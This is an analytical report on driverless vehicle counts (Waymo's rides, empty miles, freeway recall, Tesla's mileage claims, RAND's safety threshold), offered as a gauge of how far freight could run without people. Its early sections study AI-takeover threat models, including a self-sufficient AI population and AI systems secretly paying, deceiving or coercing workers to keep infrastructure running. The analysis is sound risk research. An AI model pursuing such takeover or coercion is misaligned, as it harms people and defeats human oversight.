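# Driverless vehicles as a measure of how far freight and logistics can run without people

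## What driverless operation measures, and the terms needed to read it

Driverless operation means that a vehicle does its job with no one aboard or following it who could take over the driving. Engineers have pursued it for taxis, highway trucks, delivery vans, drones, mine haul trucks, port vehicles, trains and ships, and the companies behind these projects publish counts of trips, miles and vehicles. Those counts bear on whether the transport that supplies chips, fuel and spare parts could run without people. For now, human drivers, crews and handlers deliver nearly all the servers and cooling equipment that data centres need, and nearly all the fuel and replacement parts that power stations need.

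People who study risks from AI ask how far freight and logistics can run without people because AI runs on hardware that wears out. If an AI system displaced or lost its human workforce, something would still have to keep the power stations, data centres and factories supplied. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defined a "self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, industry and robots behind them, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition depends on deployment as well as ability, so a population would not yet qualify if AI could run power plants through robots but people still did the job.

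The first work on Cotra's list is maintaining the power supply and the buildings, which robots would have to do just to keep the chips running. Growth would also require mining high-purity quartz, making wafers, etching chips and building new power sources. Freight has no entry of its own on the list, though every step needs something delivered from the step before. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, the interviewer Clara Collier raised this dependence and doubted that anyone could separate the chip and energy supply from the rest of the economy. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would take on the jobs that nobody had automated with a special machine.

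Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, with a median guess of fifty. Part of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that they lack good enough brains, while Lee points to hands, durability and the cost of repair. The other part matters more for logistics. Lee expects cheap specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of a job, with a person hired to do the rest, and one of his examples is the person who unloads the self-driving truck. If Lee is right, driverless mileage could become enormous while people still unload the cargo.

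If Cotra is right, the result might be what researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, call an "industrial explosion", in which automated industry builds more automated industry. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide it into three phases: people working under AI direction, then machines that reproduce themselves, then manufacturing with atomic precision. They discuss a case for physical output doubling every week. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* arrives at a doubling roughly every year, using the US government's tables of what industries buy from each other. That calculation assumes an economy that is already fully automated, including freight that runs without people. Figures on actual driverless fleets are one way to check the assumption about freight.

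### Could an AI simply use people?

The main objection to treating automation figures as a measure of risk is that an AI might not need driverless trucks, since it could pay, persuade or coerce truck drivers. Cotra concedes much of this, accepting that AI systems could get their infrastructure built partly by manipulating or coercing people, perhaps in secret, and could plausibly rule the world while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. People also do the physical work in Forethought's first phase.

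Michael Vermeer of the think tank RAND argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would not be easy to bring about. The Sociable lists the four conditions that the RAND report behind that article set for a true extinction threat, including the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers and the ability to persuade or deceive people. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI already in control would be in no hurry. People could then go on driving the trucks for decades, so a low driverless share would be little reassurance. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, argues that the AI need not be superhuman, because AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources.

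AI agents can already try to hire people through RentAHuman, a market that drew press attention in 2026 and invites them to post paid tasks. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited the listings that searches returned on 31 May 2026, nearly all of them from RentAHuman. Of 779 genuine tasks, 48.5% required action in the physical world. Only 72 carried a label naming an agent or bot as the requester. Those 72 came from 20 display names, and the labels cannot show who designed or supervised a task. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks. The audit covered only advertisements, so it gives no evidence that anyone did the work or got paid. It is therefore weak support for the idea that AI agents can run a workforce through this market, let alone manage a month of fuel deliveries.

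The better reply to the objection is about how many people an AI population would need. Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether the number is a million, 10,000 or 1,000, because at the low end a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. She guesses that it would take tens of millions today. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions even if AI made every decision and people with cameras and earpieces followed its instructions, which he hopes they would refuse to do. They would also have to be in the right places. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there.

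So the figures still matter under this objection, but the threshold is no longer zero workers. An AI that can use people only needs the number of human workers to be low enough that it can pay, fool or frighten them, and each job that automation removes brings it closer to that point. Dependence on people is also a safeguard, because workers can stop working. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, proposed banning robots that can do the physical jobs only humans do now, partly so that the computers would still need people to maintain them.

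Few people seem to have tried to work out how much all this adds to the danger, and the answer is unclear. The forum question *Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) notes that Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom, two prominent writers on AI risk, argue that AI could take over without general-purpose robots. It also reports finding almost nothing on how much extra risk widespread robots would bring. Cotra wants a map of the whole AI supply chain, with a count of the people the chain needs and a record of how that count falls. Transport and handling would be one part of that map.

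### The driving task, the fallback and the levels

Most claims about driverless vehicles take their terms from J3016, a standard from the engineers' association SAE International titled *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The standard defines six levels of driving automation, which depend on three other terms.

The driving task is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic: steering, speeding up and braking, watching the road, responding to what appears there (such as slowing for a cyclist), planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing when and where to travel, such as deciding to leave for the school run at eight.

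The fallback is the response when a fault prevents the system from doing its share of the driving, or when the vehicle leaves the conditions the system can handle. If adaptive cruise control fails on the motorway and the driver takes over the pedals, the driver has performed the fallback.

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a driver or system tries to bring the vehicle to when the trip cannot or should not continue. For example, a driver with a burst tyre reaches one by parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

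The term "minimal risk condition" is ambiguous, as a post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) discusses. SAE International's wording covers stopping in the current lane, moving out of traffic, or driving back to the depot. Stopping in the lane may also be classed as a "failure mitigation strategy" if the automated system has failed so badly that the vehicle has to stop without it. An operator can therefore report that a truck reached a minimal risk condition even if it is blocking a lane and someone has to retrieve it.

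The levels divide the driving task and the fallback between person and machine.

| Level | Who does the driving task | Who does the fallback | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Ordinary cruise control, which holds a speed and ignores the car ahead |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver, while the system either steers or manages speed | Driver | Adaptive cruise control that keeps a gap |
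| 2, partial | System steers and manages speed; driver watches the road and supervises | Driver | Adaptive cruise control and lane centring together |
| 3, conditional | System, within set conditions | A person who must take over when alerted | A motorway traffic-jam feature that hands back when the jam clears |
| 4, high | System, within set conditions | System | An airport shuttle on an enclosed course |
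| 5, full | System, wherever a typical driver could manage | System | A car that would take a sleeping passenger to any address by road |

The hardware and software that do the whole driving task, at Levels 3 to 5, make up an automated driving system.

The manufacturer assigns a vehicle's level according to what it intends the system to do, and SAE International says that no set of tests could settle the level conclusively. A Level 4 truck on trial is still Level 4 when it carries a safety operator, a person in the vehicle who can take over the driving. The levels do not rank difficulty. A Level 4 shuttle on an enclosed site is an easier engineering problem than a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather. The standard applies only to motor vehicles on roads open to the public, so it does not cover trains, ships, aircraft or vehicles on the closed roads of a mine.

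### The people outside the vehicle

When nobody is aboard, people may still take part from a distance through remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers the vehicle's request for information or advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In SAE International's example, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. In remote driving, the person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates. SAE International does not count remote driving as automation, and it advises against the word "unmanned" because it fits both an empty vehicle that drives itself and an empty vehicle that a person drives remotely.

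It also rejects "autonomous" because the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help for important functions, which is what anyone studying human labour needs to find out. SAE International lists the work that a driverless fleet needs: checking that vehicles are ready, dispatching them, authorising trips, handling breakdowns and emergencies, dealing with the police, and doing repairs. Support labour is this work plus charging and cleaning. A vehicle's level of automation does not indicate how much support labour its fleet uses.

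### Five questions to ask of any driverless claim

The levels leave out a lot and do not apply to ships or warehouses, so it helps to ask the same plain questions about every kind of vehicle.

1. Is anyone aboard or following? SAE International's definition of driverless operation concerns only the people in the vehicle, so a fleet with a staffed car behind every truck could meet it. The stricter sense used for freight rules that out. An observer, who rides in a truck but is not meant to drive it, needs separate mention.
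2. Where and when can the vehicle operate? The answer is its operational design domain: the roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours for which the maker designed the system. SAE International gives the example of a truck that carries parts from one sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by a fixed route, in daylight.
3. How many support hours does each vehicle-hour need? Divide the hours of support labour by the hours that the vehicles operate. A human-driven vehicle starts at about one, for the driver alone.
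4. What share of all such traffic is driverless? A fleet can double every year and remain a rounding error next to the vehicles that people drive.
5. Who does the handling? Handling means loading, unloading, securing, connecting, picking and stowing goods. It is separate from moving the vehicle, and it is where Lee's last 1% tends to sit.

A hypothetical fleet has ten electric delivery vans, one remote helper, and four depot workers who charge, clean and repair the vans. The operation is fully driverless because nobody rides in the vans or follows them. The vans work only in one mapped district, in daylight and dry weather.

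The ten vans each run eight hours a day, for a total of 80 vehicle-hours. The five staff also work eight hours each, for a total of 40 hours, so the fleet uses 0.5 support hours per vehicle-hour. With ten drivers and the same depot crew, it would use 112 hours of labour, or 1.4 per vehicle-hour. Automation has therefore removed nearly two thirds of the labour.

The ratio is also easy to change. If the vans run sixteen hours a day, a second remote helper covers the extra shift, and the depot crew stays the same, support labour rises to 48 hours and vehicle-hours to 160. The ratio drops to 0.3, even though the company employs one more person than before.

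If the city has 1,000 delivery vans, 1% of them are driverless. If each of the 10 driverless vans takes a person an hour to load and another hour to unload every day, handling takes 20 hours a day, which the support figure doesn't include. The company could still truthfully advertise that its vans cover every mile with no driver. Real fleets are staffed differently, and how long these vans could run without the depot crew is a separate question.

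## Counting robotaxi rides, vehicles and miles

Robotaxis, taxis that drive themselves, are harder to count than the ten hypothetical vans, even though they have a fuller public record than most driverless vehicles. Three American companies matter most here: Tesla, Amazon's Zoox, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet and runs most of the cars. Their announcements and the press coverage mix at least five kinds of count.

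- Paid rides leave out free trips and requests that no car answered. In California, riders requested 3.9 million Waymo trips in the last quarter of 2025. According to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a community project's compilation of state filings, Waymo completed 95.5% of them, and 95.5% carried a fare. If the second percentage is a share of completed trips, about 3.6 million were paid rides.
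- Fleet size can mean every vehicle that a company has registered, including ones that never leave the depot.
- Vehicles in service are the ones that carried riders during some period, and the answer depends heavily on who is looking. In September 2026 Tesla had 476 robotaxis registered in Texas, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*. People contributing to a tracker had seen 179 of them in the previous 30 days, and only eight with passengers in the previous week.
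- Driverless miles include testing and cruising between riders. Robotaxis in Dubai had driven more than 4 million kilometres by August 2026 and completed 7,613 passenger trips, as Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026) notes. That is over 300 miles for each trip, so whatever most of those cars were doing, it wasn't carrying passengers.
- Miles with a passenger leave out the empty miles. They are also different from passenger-miles, which Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California’s driverless taxis* uses: three people sharing a five-mile ride make 15 passenger-miles.

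### Waymo's rides and cars

Waymo gave about 10,000 paid rides a week in August 2023 and 100,000 a week a year later. In February 2026 it announced that it was giving more than 400,000 a week across six metropolitan areas and had given 15 million rides in 2025 (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo chooses when to publish its national number and how to round it, and it published the February figures while announcing a $16 billion investment. By October it was giving over half a million paid rides a week in 15 cities, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf 2026), which gives no source for the figure. If both weekly figures are right, rides grew by about a quarter in eight months while the number of cities more than doubled.

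Figures for the size of the fleet are less precise. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg table from 1 September that lists more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and only dozens in each of the newest cities. Herger puts the total at 3,800 or more. In October, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported 4,000 cars and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027, to be paid for partly with $5 billion Waymo had just borrowed. Stumpf's account of the same report adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 and attributes the plans to unnamed people familiar with them. Reaching 8,000 would have meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks, and that target is the least certain of these figures. A newly bought car also needs a depot, a charger and an area to work in before it can give rides.

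Herger also estimates 4 million Waymo rides a month nationally, or over 900,000 a week. The estimate scales up from 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area, which has just under a third of the cars. But 1.4 million appears to be the total for California, since Road to Autonomy gives 1.37 million for the state in June. California has about 55% of the cars in the Bloomberg table. Scaling from that share gives about 2.5 million rides a month, or a little under 600,000 a week, which is much closer to Stumpf's figure.

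California's public regulatory data doesn't show how many robotaxis operate in the state. Unlike Texas, California publishes no list of active vehicles, according to Platform Aeronaut's *California CPUC AV Reporting*, which found only 134 vehicle identifiers in four operators' public filings. Waymo alone had over 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

Waymo publishes its own mileage count every quarter, with a delay of about three months. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo averaged 3.90 million "rider-only" miles a week in the second quarter of 2026 and had reached 271.3 million in total since 2020. "Rider-only" means that no employee was in the car. The count seems to include miles with no rider either, because half a million rides a week at about four miles each would make only 2 million miles.

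| Count | Latest figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Rides a week, national | More than 400,000 (February 2026) | Waymo, in a funding announcement |
| Rides a week, national | Over 500,000 (October 2026) | Press report, no source given |
| Rides a week, California | About 357,000 (September 2026) | Waymo, in a compulsory filing to the state |
| Driverless miles a week, national | 3.90 million (second quarter of 2026) | Waymo, on its safety data page |
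| Cars | About 4,000 (October 2026) | Press report |
| Planned cars | 8,000, then 20,000 (ends of 2026 and 2027) | Unnamed people, through the press |

### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla's totals have risen very fast from a low base. The company claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles on its July earnings call (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and announced more than a million on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The total was nearly 3.2 million kilometres, about 2 million miles, at the end of that month, according to an account of Tesla's quarterly results on the Chinese news site Tencent (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*).

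The eight cars that people saw carrying passengers in Austin probably could not have driven all these miles. Tesla added roughly a million miles in September, or about 250,000 a week, while eight cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would cover about 40,000 a week. Tesla also ran cars in other cities, but it is more likely that contributors to the tracker missed most of the cars, or that many cars were out with no rider. A count of sightings is therefore a minimum, and probably well below the actual number of cars.

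Tesla reported driving 438,000 miles in Austin in the week ending 18 October without a safety monitor (an employee who rides along to supervise). Waymo's weekly average there was 406,000 miles. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, declared that the race "was never a real contest", but Lambert points out that he was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's average for April to June. Nationally, Tesla's best week was 558,000 miles, about a seventh of Waymo's weekly average.

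On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether that includes supervised driving. If Tesla was counting only unsupervised miles, it drove 8 million of them in nine weeks, an average of nearly 900,000 a week. Growth of 15% to 20% a week from mid-October would be enough to reach that total, and Tesla had reported double-digit weekly growth, so the claim is possible. The total would be much easier to reach if it included supervised miles. Kothari also gives a fleet of more than 1,300 vehicles, from the same crowd-sourced tracker.

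Who was in the car, or behind it, differs by company and by state.

Waymo's California rides and rider-only miles had no employee aboard. Following 4,000 cars would take thousands of drivers, so Waymo is very unlikely to use chase cars routinely.

Tesla's Austin rides began in June 2025 under supervision. By August 2026 the fleet there appeared to be running without it, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside could drive it. Miles with no monitor aboard could still include some with a staffed car behind, so they may not all be driverless in the stricter sense. Tesla's rides in the San Francisco Bay Area don't belong in a driverless total, because they have an employee in the driver's seat and run under the kind of permit a limousine company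 holds.

Zoox gives free rides in San Francisco, where its permit bars it from charging, and began paid rides in Las Vegas in August 2026. Its purpose-built vehicle has no steering wheel. Road to Autonomy describes each operator's California permits but gives no number of Zoox rides. The figure in circulation, 2,500, is the maximum number of vehicles a federal exemption allows Zoox to deploy each year, not the size of its fleet.

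### California's third quarter of 2026

The best public data on robotaxis come from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies that carry passengers in the state. Waymo reports the numbers itself, but the state requires them on a fixed schedule and in a fixed format. The public version has many redactions, and Waymo has had to correct its reports. According to notes on the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page, early Waymo reports included mileage from cars that employees were hailing or testing, and missed some trips by employees' guests.

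*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the filing for July to September 2026 lists 4.08 million rides and 33.3 million miles, and that 47.9% of the miles had no rider aboard. The other 52.1%, or 17.3 million miles, had riders aboard, which is 4.25 miles per ride. Total mileage was 8.2 miles per ride, so for each ride a car drove on average about four miles with a rider and nearly four more without one.

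Total miles rose 18% from the previous quarter while rides fell 3%. Working backwards from Hubbard's percentages gives approximate numbers for the second quarter.

| | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.21 million | 4.08 million |
| All miles | 28.2 million | 33.3 million |
| Miles with a rider | 16.6 million | 17.3 million |
| Empty miles | 11.6 million | 16.0 million |
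| Miles with a rider, per ride | 3.9 | 4.25 |
| All miles per ride | 6.7 | 8.2 |

Total mileage rose by a fifth, but this overstates the growth in service, because empty miles accounted for roughly 85% of the increase. Empty miles rose by about 4.4 million, while miles with a rider rose by about 0.7 million. The number of rides fell, but the average ride was about 8% longer, which more than made up for the fall.

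*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026), a peer-reviewed analysis of the same filings up to December 2025, describes how Waymo must divide its mileage into waiting or repositioning with no ride assigned, driving to a pick-up, and carrying a passenger. The first two are both empty driving. The miles with no ride assigned rose by 50% in the third quarter of 2026.

Hubbard offers three explanations, which could all be partly true:

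- Waymo added cars faster than riders. Weekly rides averaged about 288,000 in July and August, down from 315,000 in June, and the fleet kept growing.
- Cars were positioning for new territory. In mid-August the CPUC approved paid service across 18 counties, and Waymo's filing went from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298.
- Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, and its cars may have been badly spread out while the freeway network was only partly back.

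Waymo does not redact its monthly mileage totals, which should help show whether slack demand or expansion was the main cause of the empty miles. If it was slack demand, the empty share should have dropped in September, when rides jumped 24% to a record 357,000 a week. If it was expansion, miles with no ride assigned should have kept climbing after the mid-August approval. If Waymo already had too many cars for its riders, quickly adding thousands more under the reported plan to double the fleet would raise the empty share further.

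The jump also interrupted a long improvement. In August 2023, the first month of full-time commercial service, riders were aboard for 36% of the miles. The share was 54% over the whole period that Abdelhalim studied, and it levelled off at 55% to 57% from the middle of 2025. Empty driving per trip fell from 5.1 miles to about 2.8, then rose to 3.9 in the third quarter of 2026.

Robotaxis still drive empty miles, and there was no strong reason to expect otherwise. Abdelhalim cites a 2019 estimate that human-driven Uber and Lyft cars run empty for more than 40% of their miles. This report still counts empty miles as driverless miles, and they test the software's driving as well as miles with a passenger do. Empty miles also require some human help, since remote assistance in California rose in step with miles, even though there were fewer rides.

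### Robotaxis and the rest of ride-hailing

Waymo's announcements and filings cover only its own rides, so its share of American ride-hailing can only be estimated roughly. Half a million rides a week is 26 million a year. That would be a tenth of the national total only if Americans took 260 million ride-hailing trips a year, which is less than one per person. They surely take more than that, so Waymo's share is almost certainly under 10%. If Americans average about eight trips a year each, its share is about 1%.

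Robotaxis' share of ride-hailing trips is much higher in the cities where they operate. Waymo provided about 51,000 rides a day in California in September, and Los Angeles had a little over 40% of the cars in its two big California markets. If cars in both markets were equally busy, about 22,000 of those daily rides were in Los Angeles. That would be a tenth of the city's ride-hailing trips if the total were 220,000 a day, and a fifth if it were 110,000.

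Some indirect evidence suggests that the number of robotaxi trips is large enough to notice. Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked fewer hours and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis by the data company Gridwise reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). The timing doesn't prove that Waymo caused the decline, and a fall in drivers' pay can't be converted into a count of trips.

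The ride count is good evidence that Waymo's vehicles can drive through busy cities millions of times a quarter with no employee aboard. Its relevance to freight is limited, though, because the vehicles are passenger cars and the trips are about four miles long.

The count also leaves out handling, because taxi passengers load their own bags and get in and out by themselves. Freight has to be loaded and unloaded. If each of the 4.08 million California rides had been a delivery that needed 15 minutes of loading and 15 minutes of unloading, the handling would have taken about 2 million hours in the quarter, equivalent to around 4,000 people working full time.

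## Measuring where and when a system can drive

All those rides took place inside Waymo's operational design domain, the conditions the company built its system to handle. For freight, the domain matters more than the number of rides, because even a truck that drives perfectly can't serve a factory if the road there is outside its domain.

To specify a domain, a company lists the conditions that matter, sets a limit for each, and decides what the vehicle should do when it reaches a limit. The international standard ISO 34503 sorts the conditions into scenery (road types, junctions, roadworks), environment (rain, snow, fog, light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). A good limit is specific enough to check. "Rain under 5 mm an hour, with no standing water in the lane" leaves much less room for disagreement than "light rain".

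All the limits apply at once, so a domain can be much smaller than any single limit would make it. Suppose a truck may drive only in daylight (50% of all hours), in dry weather (80%) and when its route has no roadworks (90%). If the three conditions are independent, the truck can run for 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of the year.

Two domains are easy to compare when one contains the other. Waymo's domain in mid-May 2026 contained the one it had two weeks later, after it stopped using freeways. The domain of SAE International's example truck, which hauls parts from a port to a distribution centre, doesn't fit inside either.

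| Condition | Waymo, 18 May 2026 | Waymo, 1 June 2026 | SAE International's example truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Streets and some freeways | Streets only | One fixed 30-mile route |
| Places | Parts of several metropolitan areas | The same | One port and one distribution centre |
| Hours | Day and night | Day and night | Daylight |
| Roadworks | Street and freeway | Street only | Not specified |
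| Snow | Almost no experience | Almost no experience | Not specified |

Whether the truck's domain is "bigger" than Waymo's depends on what someone needs moved. For the factory waiting for those parts, a vehicle that can drive the right 30 miles of road is more useful than one that can drive everywhere in Phoenix.

### Square miles, cities and better measures

Companies usually announce how many square miles they cover. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). This measure counts a square mile of warehouses the same as a square mile of golf courses. Area can also grow without any extra service, as it did in Waymo's California filing for the third quarter. Hubbard calls the new territory a statement of intent, since California redacts the number of trips in each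 census tract.

City counts are also a poor measure because they give every city equal weight, however much Waymo drives there. Waymo went from six metropolitan areas in February to 14 cities on 2 September (Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By October it had 15 metropolitan areas and was preparing about a dozen more (Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Waymo's safety page lists 92.1 million driverless miles for Phoenix up to June 2026 and 8.6 million for Atlanta.

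Three other measures would be more useful, though they take more work to collect.

- The share of a region's trips covered. A trip counts only if its start, its end and a workable route between them are all inside the domain. If a service area takes in half of a region's addresses and people travelled between addresses at random, only a quarter of trips would qualify. Real trips tend to be short, so the true share would fall somewhere between a quarter and a half. For freight the unit is the lane, a regular route between two places, weighted by the loads it carries. A truck that can drive 95% of a lane covers none of it unless a person drives the rest.
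- The share of hours available. Waymo's freeways were shut to public riders for 71 days in 2026, which is 19% of a year, before counting storms or local closures.
- The time and staff needed to open a new city, from the first mapping drive to the first public ride. This is the best guide to how fast a domain could spread, and to how many people its spread depends on.

### What it takes to open a city

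Waymo starts by mapping the streets in detail in three dimensions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes these maps as a "prior", a memory of the road that speeds up validation and lets the onboard computer focus on what has changed, such as a temporary stop sign. Specialists then test the cars from behind the wheel. Next, the cars carry only employees, with nobody at the wheel, and finally they carry the public, usually a few riders at a time.

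The last steps before public service can be quick. On 8 July 2026, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that driverless operation would soon begin in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, with employees as the first riders. Eight weeks later, the public could ride in all of these cities except Las Vegas. San Diego also needed approval from California regulators, which came in mid-August. Denver and Tampa opened on the same day as San Diego without needing that approval, so it probably wasn't the only thing that determined the opening date.

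Learned driving models should shorten the earlier stages. Older systems used a separate module for each job, such as spotting pedestrians or reading traffic lights, and engineers had to maintain them all. Waymo now uses a few large models trained on data from its whole fleet, so data from Phoenix can improve driving in Tampa. It tests them in simulations where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. Another model, the "Critic", flags bad driving across millions of road miles and tens of billions of simulated miles, and people then work on the hard cases.

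Waymo gives no figure for the time or staff that this saves, although its pace of openings suggests there may be some saving. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024, roughly one city a year. Between February and October 2026 it added about nine. But it also had new investment and a much larger fleet, and no one outside the company can tell how much of the speed came from better models and how much from hiring more people. Comparing the staff-hours spent on the fifth and fifteenth cities would settle the question. Waymo still makes the maps and uses specialists for testing, so the models have not removed either job.

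### Roadworks and the freeway pause

Waymo opened freeways to public riders in November 2025 (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Problems began the following spring, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo had to file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, gives an unusually detailed chronology.

On 11 April one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway roadworks, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled planned closures like these. Then on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. One passenger posted that the car had gone through cones and swerved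 around trucks with police behind it.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported the company's confirmation. Service on ordinary streets continued. On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. The interim remedy, until new software was ready, was to restrict where the vehicles could go (NHTSA, 2026).

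The updated software is better at recognising freeway construction zones, ranks them above other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. As part of the fix, Waymo also changed its operations to spot planned closures in advance and to let people give more remote help to a car that gets into one.

According to the recall report, Waymo's cars returned to freeways on 25 June, but public freeway rides did not resume until 29 July, so the first cars back presumably carried no customers. Public rides resumed first in Phoenix, with the Bay Area and Los Angeles due to follow within days (Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

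California rides fell 13% from their April peak of 330,400 a week to their low in July and August. Hubbard notes that the dip matches the freeway pause, but the pause can't fully explain it, because freeways were also shut throughout June, when rides held up better. The average ride was longer in the third quarter, as one would expect when freeways reopen, but the larger service area and airport trips may also have contributed.

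Waymo could keep operating because its cars could still drive on streets. A trucking company that drove only on freeways would have lost all its driverless service for ten weeks because of a fault that every vehicle shared.

### Floods and snow

A separate recall in 2026 covered about 3,800 vehicles after some robotaxis drove onto flooded roads. Waymo also suspended service in Atlanta when one of its cars stopped in a flood, according to The Independent's *Why Waymo is pausing freeway rides across US* (2026). As with roadworks, the road was inside the mapped area and the car could normally drive it, but conditions had changed overnight and the car still entered.

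There is almost no public evidence on how driverless vehicles perform in snow. According to Waymo's safety page, its cities had no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash data nor the human figures used for comparison cover snow. Denver, open to the public since September, will be the first real test. Because Waymo's mileage figures lag, results from a winter there won't appear until spring 2027, and Denver may need longer to accumulate enough miles for a comparison.

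### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Their paper, *Driving to Safety*, used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark.

Suppose the cars really do kill at that rate, r = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). The more miles with no death, the harder it is to believe that the true rate is as high as r. For 95% confidence, the chance has to fall to 5%:

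n = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

RAND pointed out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. At the time, this seemed to suggest that road testing alone could never prove safety. At its pace in the second quarter of 2026, Waymo would cover that distance in about 70 weeks.

At the end of October 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles (观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026). In the same results, Alphabet reported an operating loss of $2.05 billion for the division that includes Waymo (Fraga, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, 2026). Waymo's mileage is past RAND's threshold, but this proves less than it seems to, for several reasons.

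The formula applies only when there have been no deaths, but at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a row of vehicles stopped at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. Waymo's safety page combines deaths with serious injuries, and its percentages work out at three such crashes, one around Phoenix and two in the Bay Area. With one death, the distance needed for 95% confidence rises to about 435 million miles, with two to about 580 million, and with three to about 710 million.

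Waymo's count should include deaths that other drivers caused, because the human rate includes deaths regardless of blame. Excluding them only for Waymo would bias the comparison in its favour. A different mismatch biases the comparison against Waymo, because the national rate spreads one death over the miles of every vehicle in the crash, while a tally of Waymo's crashes assigns the whole death to one car. A robotaxi fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would therefore have a measured rate above 1.09.

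The software has also changed. RAND's calculation applies to a single system, while Waymo built up its miles over years of updates, including the freeway repair in June. Waymo was also starting to test a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with specialists aboard. Miles driven on earlier versions are still evidence if each version is at least as good as the last, but an update can introduce a fault that those miles would not have revealed.

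The domain has changed as well. All 271.3 million miles up to June come from the five metropolitan areas on the safety page, so the total apparently leaves out the newer cities. Most of those miles were on streets in places without snow, whereas the rate of 1.09 covers the whole country, including icy rural highways at night.

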